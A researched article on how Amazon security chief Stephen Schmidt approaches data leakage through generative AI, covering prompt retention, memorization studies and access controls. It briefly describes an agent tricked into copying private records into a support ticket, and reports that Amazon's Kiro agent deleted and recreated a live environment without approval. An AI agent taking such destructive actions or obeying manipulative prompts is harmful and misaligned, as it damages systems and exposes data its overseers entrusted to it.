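# Stephen Schmidt on data leakage and employee use of generative AI at Amazon

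## Schmidt's job and how company data can leak through a chatbot

Stephen Schmidt is Amazon's chief security officer, responsible for both physical and information security. In talks and interviews he has explained how Amazon tries to keep confidential data safe while its staff use generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. Amazon defines confidential data loosely. HR Grapevine's *Amazon's leaked warning to employees is a much-needed reminder* (2024) quotes a staff email that describes it as generally "data that is not publicly available", whether about Amazon, its customers or its employees.

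Schmidt came to Amazon from the FBI, where he served as acting chief technology officer and ran the bureau's platforms for technical collection and analysis, according to RSA Conference's speaker profile, *Stephen Schmidt*. He told GeekWire in June 2024 that he had spent much of his career on Russian and Chinese counterintelligence, and that hackers have the same motives as spies: money, ideology, coercion or ego. HumanX's conference biography, *Steve Schmidt*, lists him as chief information security officer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, from 2010 to 2022. Andy Jassy, who had built AWS before becoming Amazon's chief executive, then put him in charge of security for the whole company. CRN's *AWS Gets New CISO As Stephen Schmidt Takes Amazon.com Role* reported that Schmidt would report directly to Jassy, and the security chiefs of Amazon's separate businesses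 would report to Schmidt.

In the AWS interview *Right-Sizing Security Across Amazon Businesses* (2025), Schmidt said each business has its own security chief because he wants someone who thinks only about that business every day. He holds all the chiefs to the same measurements. At AWS, every new feature must also pass an application security review, a check for security faults, before launch; other Amazon businesses had not been able to afford that. By August 2025, Schmidt oversaw the business chiefs through CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, according to IT Brew's *Amazon CISO's amazing career journey* (2025). Schmidt still held his post in December 2026, when EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* carried his remarks on AI agents, systems that answer questions and also take actions such as changing files or settings.

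Schmidt explained in the AWS interview why his title omits the usual word "information." He argued that as companies get better at keeping hackers out of their computers, adversaries go back to using people. But an honest employee can hand company data to a chatbot with no adversary involved.

### What happens to a prompt

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on a large language model (LLM), a kind of generative AI model trained on large amounts of text. The prompt is everything a user sends to the model, including pasted text and attached files. ChatGPT is a third-party tool for Amazon employees because another company runs it, so a prompt leaves Amazon's computers as soon as an employee presses Enter. An internal tool is one that Amazon runs for its own staff, even if another company made the model. Amazon can build internal tools on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS product that Amazon and its customers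 use to run models from several makers.

Employees can put a lot of company data into a prompt. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, described one Samsung employee who reportedly uploaded confidential source code while asking ChatGPT to fix a database, and another who shared an entire meeting so that ChatGPT would produce minutes.

Once the prompt arrives, the provider stores it. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, collects providers' terms as of September 2025. Anthropic kept consumer chats for 30 days if the user opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Google kept activity in its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default. In May 2025, a federal court hearing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. The order covered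 both consumers and customers who used OpenAI's models through their own software.

A chatbot provider's reviewers can read the conversations it stores, and so can intruders. Google told Gemini users that human reviewers "read, annotate, and process" conversations, and it kept the reviewed ones for up to three years even if the user deleted them. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the public. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat history and secret keys. A breach at OmniGPT the next month exposed over 34 million user messages. As Mireshghallah and Li point out, the model plays no direct part in cases like these; the leak is an ordinary failure by a company that holds other companies' prompts.

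The provider may also train a later model on the prompts. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better, and a model that has memorized a passage can reproduce it for a stranger. This is the slowest and least certain way for data to leak, since the provider has to select the prompt for training, the model has to memorize it, and someone has to send a request that brings it out. In 2025 OpenAI trained on the chats of free and Plus users unless they opted out, and excluded its enterprise customers by default.

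A promise not to train on a customer's data prevents leaks through training, but reviewers, intruders and courts can still reach stored prompts. A zero-retention agreement, under which the provider agrees not to keep prompts, gives more protection, and Mireshghallah and Li report that customers with such agreements were exempt from the preservation order. Even when individual users had opted out of training, OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on a whole conversation if they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Schmidt therefore tells companies to ask how a tool's provider handles their data as well as whether it trains on it.

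An internal tool avoids most of this, but it can show employees company data they aren't allowed to see. Many company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model to answer from. If the lookup uses the software's own broad access instead of the asker's, a junior employee who asks about next year's plans might get an answer drawn from a board paper. This can happen without a break-in or any training on the data, so a no-training promise doesn't prevent it. Schmidt said in the AWS interview that an assistant must return only what the person asking is allowed to see at that moment, and that most people "have not even thought about that problem yet".

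*Think like a hacker and play the long game* (MacLellan, 2023) reports that Amazon severely limits how much data any employee can reach at one time. In it, Schmidt names the misuse of legitimate access as one of the two dangers smaller companies should worry about most. An assistant with access to everything would undo such a limit, even if nobody intended it to. Agents increase the risk. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which a malicious user tricked an agent with high database privileges into reading private records and writing them into a support ticket, where the user could see them.

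### The warning of January 2023

Amazon faced the problem of company data leaking through a third-party chatbot within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Outsiders know about this from leaked Slack messages and screenshots that appeared in Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023). The article does not mention Schmidt, and Amazon's spokesperson did not respond to the reporter.

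In December 2022, employees asked in a Slack channel whether they could use ChatGPT for work. A senior corporate lawyer answered that they should not give it "any Amazon confidential information (including Amazon code you are working on)". She explained that what they typed might become training data for a later version, and that Amazon would not want the output to resemble its confidential information. She added that she had "already seen instances where its output closely matches existing material".

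Amazon had also put up a warning page. Employees who opened ChatGPT on a work device read that the service "may not be approved for use by Amazon Security" and could click "Acknowledge" to continue. Business Insider called this an internal guardrail, but the term usually means a technical limit on what may go into an AI system, what may come out, or who may use it for what, and this page was only a reminder. Staff in the channel said they knew of no company policy on ChatGPT, and some were already asking ChatGPT to improve internal code. Security specialists call the use of AI tools that an employer has not approved shadow AI. Amazon's case was less clear because the company had neither approved ChatGPT nor clearly forbidden it, though firmer rules came later.

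The lawyer's message included a prediction about how employees' inputs might be used and an observation that ChatGPT's output had matched "existing material". The prediction was sound, since OpenAI's terms at the time required users to agree that it could use their inputs and the chatbot's outputs. The observation has been remembered longer because Business Insider described the matching material in its headline as coming from "inside the company", though the lawyer's quoted words didn't specify that. Readers of the headline could easily conclude that ChatGPT was already repeating what Amazon's staff had typed into it.

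The dates make that conclusion very unlikely. OpenAI (2022) stated in its launch post that it built ChatGPT by further training a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. According to AIwire (2022), the GPT-3.5 models learned from text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021, so that data could not have included anything an Amazon engineer typed into ChatGPT in December 2022.

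There is still a small chance that company data leaked through training, in one of two ways. OpenAI planned regular updates and was collecting user feedback, so an early update could have drawn on the first weeks of chats, though there is no evidence in the report that one did. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT partly on the dataset for an earlier model, InstructGPT, which Mireshghallah and Li cite as a case of training on user interactions. Text typed into an older OpenAI service is therefore a conceivable source.

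More ordinary explanations fit better. The material may have been public before late 2021, in documentation, open-source code or a forum post. An AWS team found that ChatGPT did "a very good job" on AWS support questions, as one would expect from a model trained on AWS's public manuals. Another employee gave it interview questions for a coding job and it solved several, but any correct solution to a standard programming problem will look much like the one Amazon has on file.

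The prompt itself may also have contained the material. An employee who pastes in a function and asks for a cleaner version will get back something very close to Amazon's code, and the Slack messages show employees doing this. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the extreme case, a "parrot" prompt that supplies a passage and asks the model to repeat it. The output matches perfectly but reveals nothing about training. The paper recommends comparing how readily a model produces the suspect text with how readily it produces similar text that it never trained on. Without the prompts, the outputs and the documents they matched, nobody outside Amazon can tell which explanation is right. The OECD's *Amazon Warns Employees Against Sharing Confidential Data with ChatGPT*, a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, classes the episode as a hazard rather than a leak that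 had happened, which seems correct.

### How often models reproduce what they trained on

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, asked in the same Business Insider article whether people could eventually extract private corporate information from ChatGPT with clever prompts. Researchers have since partly answered her question.

Models copy their training data at low rates in ordinary use. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three models whose complete training data is public, so that they could search it for every output. They counted outputs of at least 50 tokens (the word-pieces in which models read and write) that appeared in full in a training document. At most 0.03% of outputs met this test when the prompt was a natural sentence from outside the training data, compared with 0.14%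 to 0.52% when it was the opening of a training document. In three of four pairings of model and training data, the models copied about as much or more when given no prompt, or a single common word, as when given a document's opening. Most of that text was licences, code and templates that occur many times over. Makers of commercial chatbots keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't run the same check on those chatbots.

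Amazon's lawyer was most worried about code, and researchers have compared models trained on particular code with matched models that weren't. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave models the opening of a function from their training data and compared the continuation with the original. They chose functions with logic that an owner would plausibly want to protect. On one set of Python functions, 1.6% of the continuations were nearly word for word. But the rate was 1.2% for an earlier version of the same model that had not yet trained on that set, either because it had seen near-identical code elsewhere or because the code was predictable boilerplate. Across all the tests, 0.3% to 1.0% of functions were reproduced nearly verbatim by the model that had trained on them but not by the comparison model. This strongly supports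 a mundane explanation of the lawyer's "instances", since most close matches in that Python test did not require exposure to the particular code.

In the same study, Meeus and colleagues also ran the original functions and the models' versions on the same inputs. They found that the models had reproduced the behaviour of 0.3% to 3.4% of functions in rewritten code, again only after exposure. In one example, a model reproduced hard-coded values for particular cities inside a completely restructured function. A company that searched outputs for copies of its own text would miss nearly all such cases.

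A model is much more likely to reproduce text it has seen many times. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tried to recover email addresses from the archive of the failed energy company Enron, which is part of a known training set. It recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once (about one in 600) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred 50 times or more (about one in four). The rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then rose steeply. Repetition probably also helps explain why *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) could get thousands of words of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly verbatim, from every commercial model it tested. A function pasted in by one engineer is much less likely to be reproduced than a famous novel, but the risk is greater for a shared library that hundreds of engineers paste in week after week.

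These figures mostly concern the first round of training, in which any one document is a tiny share of the data. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets, often training on them several times, and Mireshghallah and Li note that those sets commonly include data from users. Memorization is much stronger at that stage. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), two small fine-tuned models reproduced 33.5% and 44.8% of the phone numbers that had appeared only once in the fine-tuning data. The Enron figure of one in 600 may therefore understate the risk to a secret that an employee types into a chatbot once. The phone-number figures probably overstate it for a large commercial model, because such a model learns from far more data at a time.

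## The three questions Schmidt asks about an AI tool

The risk of giving company data to a chatbot depends largely on what the provider does with it. Schmidt asks three questions about an AI tool: where is our data, what happens with a query and any data attached to it, and is the output accurate enough? He listed them in November 2023 at re:Invent, AWS's annual customer conference. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, he said they guide how Amazon's security teams think about generative AI for internal use. In June 2024, he told GeekWire that other companies should ask the same questions.

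### What he wants checked

Schmidt's question about where data is applies to its whole route. He told GeekWire that business teams send data to a model when they train, customise and query it, and that a company should know who handled the data, and how securely, throughout. At re:Invent he said the company should encrypt data in transit and in storage, and confirm that permissions to use it are as narrow as possible. Encryption protects data from somebody who taps a connection or copies a disk, but not from a person or an assistant with permission to read far more than the job needs, so narrow permissions matter just as much.

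Schmidt's question about queries covers more than the words an employee types. He asked whether the provider uses the model's answer, and the user's reaction to it, for further training, and added, "What about the file that that user submitted as part of the query?" The reaction matters because, under OpenAI's terms, a thumbs-down can override an opt-out from training. He also wanted companies to treat the back-and-forth of a chat as a compliance risk, presumably because each follow-up adds detail. In January 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal more bluntly that company data must not enter a vendor's training model.

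Accuracy differs from the other two questions because an answer can be wrong without any data leaving the company. Schmidt gave the example that a company using an LLM to write software must check that the code is well written and follows good practice before putting it into production. Faulty code is a security risk because it can give attackers a way in. The amount of checking needed varies, and he told GeekWire that "it's really the use case that defines the relative risk".

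A reviewer can use the questions to decide what to find out about a tool, but they don't specify which answers are acceptable. A company also can't act on every answer, because it has almost no control over some tools.

### The scoping matrix

AWS's Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix sorts tools by how much the customer controls. AWS published it in October 2023, according to AWS News' *Securing generative AI* (2023), and Schmidt presented it at AWS's re:Inforce security conference the following June. Pluralsight, a training company and AWS partner, describes his keynote in *How to create a flywheel for generative AI security operations* (2024). In that account, a company first works out which of the matrix's five "scopes" its tool falls into, then answers the three questions for that scope.

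The examples below come from a slide that AWS (2024) showed at a US government workshop. The division of control follows the post on security controls in AWS's *Securing generative AI* series.

| Scope | AWS's examples | What the customer controls | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consumer app | ChatGPT, Midjourney, Amazon's PartyRock | The data it sends | Setting rules for staff, and blocking or inspecting traffic |
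| 2. Enterprise app | Salesforce Einstein GPT, Amazon CodeWhisperer | The data it sends, under a business contract | Vetting the vendor and its terms, and setting user roles |
| 3. Pre-trained model | Claude or Llama 2 on Amazon Bedrock | The application and its data | Building the application securely, and deciding what each user may see |
| 4. Fine-tuned model | Customised models on Bedrock | Also the fine-tuning data and the resulting model | Choosing that data with care, and restricting access to the model |
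| 5. Self-trained model | Amazon Titan | Everything | Everything, including data terms for its own users |

The first two scopes differ only in the contract, and AWS uses the same data-flow diagram for both. An employee who pays for a chatbot subscription on the standard terms is still in Scope 1. In Scope 2 the company can negotiate the terms, though it still relies on controls that the vendor runs. AWS suggests asking whether the vendor passes data to another company whose model it uses. This is easy to overlook when a familiar scheduling or sales product gains an AI feature, which the existing agreement may not cover.

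In Scope 3, the customer writes the application and is responsible for its mistakes. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* explains that a model has no access control of its own, so the application has to filter data before the model receives it. AWS gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that looks up an account record containing an internal fraud score. Leaving the score out of the data sent to the model is safer than instructing the model to keep it secret, because a cleverly worded prompt might get around the instruction.

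A company can't delete a single record from a fine-tuned model, and access rules don't solve this. To remove one, it has to take the record out of the data and fine-tune again. AWS also advises treating the model as just as sensitive as the data used to train it. That seems right, because small fine-tuned models have readily reproduced phone numbers that appeared only once in their training data. Scope 5 gives a company full knowledge of its training data but requires the most money, time and expertise.

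More control over a tool does not by itself make it safer. A badly built Scope 3 application could expose more data than a well-run enterprise product, because the customer has taken over work that the vendor would otherwise do.

### One contract and three tools

An employee who wants a summary of a confidential supply contract could use a personal ChatGPT account, ChatGPT Enterprise, or an application the company has built on Bedrock.

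With the personal account, the contract sits on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it and then erases it within 30 days, with exceptions for legal reasons and for data it has stripped of identifying details. Training is still on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The employee can switch it off, or use a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on but may keep for up to 30 days. Switching training off still leaves an exception for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Whatever the setting, OpenAI may also use material from sessions in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive security work, though that matters more to security engineers than to someone summarising a contract.

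The employer controls none of this, has no agreement with OpenAI covering the account, and cannot know which settings the employee chose. The privacy instalment of AWS's *Securing generative AI* recommends treating anything typed into a consumer app as public, which rules out sharing the contract there.

The answers are much better for ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, encrypts it in transit and in storage, and has completed an independent audit of its security controls. Customers can also hold their own encryption keys, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. But the contract is still on OpenAI's systems, and by default it stays there until the user deletes the chat. An Enterprise customer can have chats deleted automatically, but the minimum retention period is 90 days, three times as long as OpenAI may keep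 a temporary chat from a free account.

Access inside the company needs checking too. ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' terms, noted in May 2026 that workspace administrators could now view, export and delete any user's conversations. An administrator with no part in the deal could therefore read the contract, and Schmidt's check on permissions should reveal that risk. The same revision let OpenAI keep deleted chats beyond 30 days where reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm.

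On Bedrock, the answer depends on the model. If the application uses Claude Opus 4.8, AWS stores neither the contract nor the summary and sends nothing to Anthropic, the model's maker, whatever the account's settings. If it uses Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, AWS keeps both for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic still receives nothing. For Fable 5 and 5.1, staff may review only material that an automated classifier has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged material, for up to 30 days.

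If a company lets AWS process requests in other regions to spread the load, any retained copy sits in the region that handled the request. That could matter a great deal for a contract that must stay in one country. Some customers can avoid retention on the newer Claude models through the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, but for Fable 5 and 5.1 AWS promises this only until 31 December 2026. After that, it plans to let those customers hold the stored data and the encryption keys themselves.

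AWS does not use customers' prompts to train the models on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. But its promises don't cover the company's own application. If that application logs every request, the log contains another copy of the contract, and the company must decide who can read it.

A company can't tell from a provider's data terms whether the summary will be right. All three tools might use the same model, and a summary that misses a cap on liability is equally dangerous from any of them. Somebody has to check it against the contract. For applications a company builds itself, AWS suggests that people test the output regularly, for instance once a week. The company can also run trials of the two ready-made products, but it cannot build its own check into the software.

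So the employee should not use the personal account. The enterprise product and the Bedrock application could both be acceptable. Bedrock with a zero-retention model leaves the fewest copies with a provider, as long as the company has built its application properly.

### A provider can keep data without training on it

The rule Schmidt gave the Wall Street Journal does little to distinguish these products. ChatGPT Enterprise and every model on Bedrock meet it by default, but they differ in how long a copy of the data is kept and who may read it. Ali Shahriyari, chief technology officer of the deepfake-detection firm Reality Defender, was willing to trust the mainstream companies on training, but he objected in SiliconANGLE's *Shadow AI* (2025) that large providers "may not train on the data, but they still have it".

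The three questions work better than the rule, because a company that asks where its data is should discover a stored copy. But the examples Schmidt gave GeekWire for the question about queries all concern training, so a reader could easily ask only about that. It would be useful to add the question "How long do you keep our data, and who can read it?"

### Amazon's interest in the answers

Amazon sells services that do well on these questions. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* puts AWS at roughly $150 billion a year and describes it as Anthropic's primary training partner. VentureBeat (2023) reported that Schmidt's re:Invent talk also introduced AWS security products and mentioned Bedrock. He told the audience that customers should control their data and be able to "use the model of your choice", which is roughly how AWS pitches Bedrock. At the same conference,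 AWS's chief executive launched Amazon Q, a workplace assistant, and argued that security had to be part of the design from the start, according to CRN's *AWS CEO's 6 Boldest Re:Invent Remarks*.

Amazon's commercial interest is easier to see in the matrix than in the questions. AWS's current page on the matrix says a company may need to build its own application, in Scopes 3 to 5, for tasks such as "summarizing proprietary or sensitive business data". On the 2024 slide, every example in those scopes is an Amazon service. Yet AWS's own post on controls accepts that a company might approve an enterprise app for all classes of data. Its privacy post warns that most enterprise vendors want customers' data for training and that customers will probably consent by default, but under OpenAI's current business terms the default is the reverse. Building an application is a reasonable way to summarise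 a contract, but the case that a company needs to build one is weak. A company that does so also doesn't have to buy from Amazon, since OpenAI offers qualifying customers zero retention when they connect their own software to its models.

The reply to the charge of self-interest is that the questions apply to any vendor, and in June 2026 they applied to Amazon itself. AWS had promised that humans would not review Bedrock prompts and that it would not share them with the makers of the models. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 on the condition that customers agree to share their data. Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review to detect patterns of misuse that a single exchange would not reveal. Near the end of its announcement, AWS warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

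Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher writing for Securosis, asked where the retained data would be stored and who could read it. AWS wrote that the data left its boundary, but Anthropic wrote on its support page that the data was inside the customer's AWS environment. Farris thought both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data there, but he argued that customers could no longer claim that a model's maker never saw their prompts. He also complained that AWS had given security teams no warning, although a single command could change the setting for a whole account.

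Anthropic's stated purpose was to detect misuse, so a company that asked only about training might have accepted the new terms, while one that asked where its data was would have stopped before accepting them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that AWS withdrew the model three days after the launch, at Anthropic's request, because of a US export-control directive. By November Fable 5 was available under the current terms, which keep the data with AWS and leave any review to AWS's staff. Customers can also set a policy that stops anyone in their organisation from turning retention on.

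Amazon's customers still have to ask about each model separately. The AWS help page says that Bedrock prompts are not used for training and that Bedrock does not store them, but the claim about storage is no longer true of every model. AWS (2026) also notes that Anthropic's extra retention and review policies for Fable 5.1 apply wherever a customer buys it, so switching supplier would not necessarily avoid them.

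## How Amazon monitors, limits and reviews AI use

A company can ask Schmidt's three questions only about the AI tools it knows it has. When customers ask him how to use AI safely, he first asks how many of their applications use it. In the AWS panel discussion *Adapting Security Practices to the New Threat Landscape* (2025), he said most reply that they counted last month or last quarter. He thinks developers move too quickly for such a count to stay accurate.

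### Finding new applications

Amazon's security staff can see every time a developer sends a request to a generative AI model from a corporate laptop or a production machine (a computer that runs a live service). When the staff first counted the company's generative AI applications, they told Jassy that more than 1,000 were in operation or development, and Schmidt remembered that Jassy looked shocked. Schmidt welcomed the number as a sign that developers were keen, but said his teams had to hustle to keep up.

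The figure includes unfinished applications as well as live ones, and does not show how many were risky. Amazon passes what it sees to its application security teams, who use it to understand what each service is doing. For example, if a new program on a production server starts sending text to a model, a reviewer can find the team responsible and ask what data the prompts contain. Without this monitoring, the reviewer would have to wait for the team to report the program.

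Schmidt advises other companies to ask how long a new application can exist before they know about it, a delay he calls latency. If a company counts its applications every quarter, one that starts the day after a count can run unseen for about 90 days. If developers start two a day, about 180 will be missing from the list just before the next count. A weekly count would reduce that to 14. A system like Amazon's detects an application at its first call, so the only remaining delay is the time before somebody looks into it.

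Ninety days is a very long time for an attacker. Schmidt said on the same panel that when Amazon puts a decoy server on the internet, an attacker finds it in under 90 seconds and tries to break in within three minutes. Many AI prototypes are never exposed to the internet, but a developer who carelessly exposes one has almost no time to fix the mistake.

The system Schmidt described detects calls from machines that Amazon controls, so it would miss an employee who retypes a confidential plan into a chatbot on a personal phone. A reviewer also can't tell from the fact of a call whether the prompt contained a secret. By May 2026 Schmidt was describing a broader inventory. According to a machine-written summary by Recall, he said in an interview for TechCrunch's Equity podcast that companies need to know which AI tools they have, where those tools are installed, what data the tools can reach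 and where that data goes.

Amazon also tracks AI use to encourage more of it. Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, reported that managers have a dashboard showing which AI tools their staff use and how often, and that some managers aim for 80% of their team to use the tools every week. An Amazon spokesperson said the company wanted to understand which tools teams were using and whether they worked well. The pressure to use AI gives the security teams more applications to find and review.

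### Limiting what each person can reach

Amazon's internal systems check much more than a password when an employee requests data. In the February 2025 AWS interview, Schmidt said they check the employee's job and location, and whether the laptop is in the expected state with its security updates installed. They also check the day of the week and whether the employee normally works at that hour. Amazon compares the request with the employee's habits and with what is normal for someone in the same job.

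Each comparison can catch what the other misses. A thief with a stolen password may ask for documents that are ordinary for the victim's job, but from an unfamiliar laptop at an unusual hour. An accountant who has read satellite designs every evening for a month may look normal compared with his own record, but not compared with other accountants. Such checks will sometimes stop an honest employee who is travelling or covering for a colleague, so a company needs a quick way to correct these mistakes.

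An AI assistant can bypass these controls if it looks up documents with its own access rather than the user's. Suppose a personnel manager working on a confidential reorganisation and an engineer on the robotics team both ask the same assistant what will change in the team next quarter. The assistant uses RAG to search a store that holds the team's schedule and the draft reorganisation plan.

To keep the plan from the engineer, the software has to pass the asker's identity to the search, which then skips anything that person isn't allowed to open. The manager gets an answer based on both documents, and the engineer gets one based only on the schedule. As with the fraud score in AWS's customer-service example, the check must come before the model receives the text. It must also happen for every question, because reusing the manager's stored answer for the engineer could reveal the plan.

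Schmidt also wants the answer to depend on where the person is and what equipment they are using, so even the manager should get less information if she asks from an unpatched laptop in a country where she has never worked. He acknowledged that the software industry had not fully solved the problem.

Schmidt thinks limits on access are necessary even with good staff. On the January panel he called Amazon's employees "universally well-intentioned" but added that they are human and get into money trouble, dislike a decision or have a bad day. Fortune (2023) reported that criminals had bribed an Amazon employee in 2021, and that the company monitors how staff use their access. Schmidt also noted that in small businesses everybody can usually see everything. Limiting access protects data from a bribed employee and reduces the damage from an honest mistake or a stolen password.

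Schmidt also wants guardrails around the AI itself, and said he didn't care which system a company used for them. At AWS's re:Inforce conference in June 2024, he recommended controls on both inputs and outputs, for example to block certain terms or topics. Such controls can stop a prompt, whereas employees could click past Amazon's 2023 warning page. But a filter for a project's name will miss a description that doesn't use the name. Filters work best as a second layer, behind permissions that prevent the model from accessing the project's documents.

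### Reviewing without blocking

Strict controls can also lead people to avoid the security team. Schmidt said at re:Inforce that a company that finds people skilled in both AI and security will be tempted to put them on every project, which is "logical, but it doesn't scale", according to Pluralsight. Ten specialists who each needed a week to review an application would take about two years to get through 1,000. Developers would not wait that long, and Schmidt warned that they eventually find ways around a security team that blocks them. The company can then no longer see or limit their work.

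His alternative is a small team of specialists who make resources for other teams. "They're a gas pedal, not a gate," he said. The specialists write standards for handling confidential data, models and prompts, and a guide to threat modelling, which means working out in advance how somebody could attack or misuse a system and what would stop them. They also build testing tools and put the results where every team can see them.

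A team building an assistant for personnel questions could use all of these. The standards would specify which records the team may put in a prompt. The team might use the threat-modelling guide to consider the risk of a document with hidden instructions for the model. The shared tests could include a prompt that had made another team's assistant reveal too much, so the team could check its own assistant for the same problem.

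The specialists do not replace the application security review, which Schmidt wants AI applications to go through repeatedly. Companies normally review software again after a significant change to its code. In Pluralsight's *AWS re:Inforce* (2024), Schmidt says that with AI "the model is the code" and that responses change as users interact with it. He is right that AI applications need repeated reviews, but ordinary use doesn't change a model's internal numbers unless the developer trains it again. The reviews are needed because the supplier may replace the model, the documents it searches will change, and attackers will find new prompts. Any of these can make an application unsafe without a change to its code.

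Models also give varying answers to the same question, as Schmidt noted in AWS's *AI security strategies from Amazon and the CIA* (2025), so passing one test is weak evidence that an assistant won't leak data. If an assistant reveals a confidential detail in 1% of its answers to a certain prompt, a single test would miss the problem 99% of the time. A hundred independent tests would all miss it about 37% of the time, and 300 about 5% of the time.

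In Runtime's *Amazon CSO Steve Schmidt*, Schmidt said that most teams at Amazon cannot launch until the security review is finished. The company reviews thousands of applications a month, and reviews could once add months to development. To speed them up, Amazon trained LLMs on its past reviews, including the faults reviewers had found and the changes that fixed them. The models flag similar faults in new applications for a person to examine. In the February 2025 interview, Schmidt expected AI to cut the human work in these reviews by 60% to 70% over time, but said the project was "still in the science stage".

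Junior reviewers benefit most, because the models give them some of their senior colleagues' knowledge. But a model trained on past faults may be weaker at spotting new kinds of faults, which AI applications are likely to produce. The model is also as sensitive as its training data, which records weaknesses in Amazon's own software.

### Human review and the outages

Schmidt told Runtime that Amazon does not put LLM-written code into production until a human has reviewed it, because "LLMs are not perfect". Amazon also uses the reviewers' corrections in training. Employees' accounts partly support him. One engineer told Bansal that a colleague had praised an AI agent for saving a week of work, but that reviewers had left dozens of comments pointing out basic faults in its code. The review caught these faults but used up some of the time the agent had saved. Another employee told Bansal that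 instructors in several training sessions had said staff could simply ask the AI to check its own work.

Two outages test the claim more severely. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that an AWS system went down for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Three employees said Amazon's older coding assistant, Q Developer, was involved in an earlier outage. Employees said the tools had the same permissions as the engineers running them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval in either case, though they normally would.

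Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

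Amazon and the Financial Times' sources disagree about who is to blame but describe much the same failure. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". That may well be an employee's mistake, but the company is responsible for setting permissions so that one mistake does little damage, as Schmidt recommends. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which strongly suggests that such access had not always required a second person's approval.

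The December outage is consistent with what Schmidt told Runtime, because he was talking about code and Kiro had changed a live system. It fits much less well with his statement in June 2025, six months before the outage, that when AI is going to take an action, a skilled person has to confirm that it is the right thing to do at that moment. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention".

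No confidential data leaked in either outage, as far as the reports show. But an agent that can delete an environment because it has an engineer's permissions can probably also read whatever the engineer can, so the same weakness could cause a leak.

In March 2026 Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, acknowledged in a note that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that senior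 engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes.

Amazon denied adding any approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI at all, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, human involvement didn't prevent the error, and permission checks wouldn't have either, since the engineer was presumably allowed to read the wiki. The engineer needed a way to check the advice against a more reliable source.

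### Proving what an agent can reach

On 1 December 2026 AWS launched a preview of Greenlight, a service that checks an AI agent's actions against a company's rules. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that businesses usually make a person approve an agent's important decisions, which leaves the agent waiting much of the time. With Greenlight, people approve the rules in advance and software enforces them.

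Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination until a team allows it. An LLM drafts rules from material the team selects, such as security standards and records of past activity. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Greenlight then checks for conflicting rules and for routes to data outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a proposed rule, the team can see which past actions it would have blocked. The rules are enforced outside the agent's software, so the agent can't change or bypass them.

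The service finds those routes by automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules and facts. For example, a company might bar an expenses agent from its payroll records but let it use a reporting tool. If the tool can read payroll records and will pass them to any user, the agent can reach them. A tester might try hundreds of requests without discovering this. Automated reasoning can find the route from the permissions alone, or prove that no request can reach the records.

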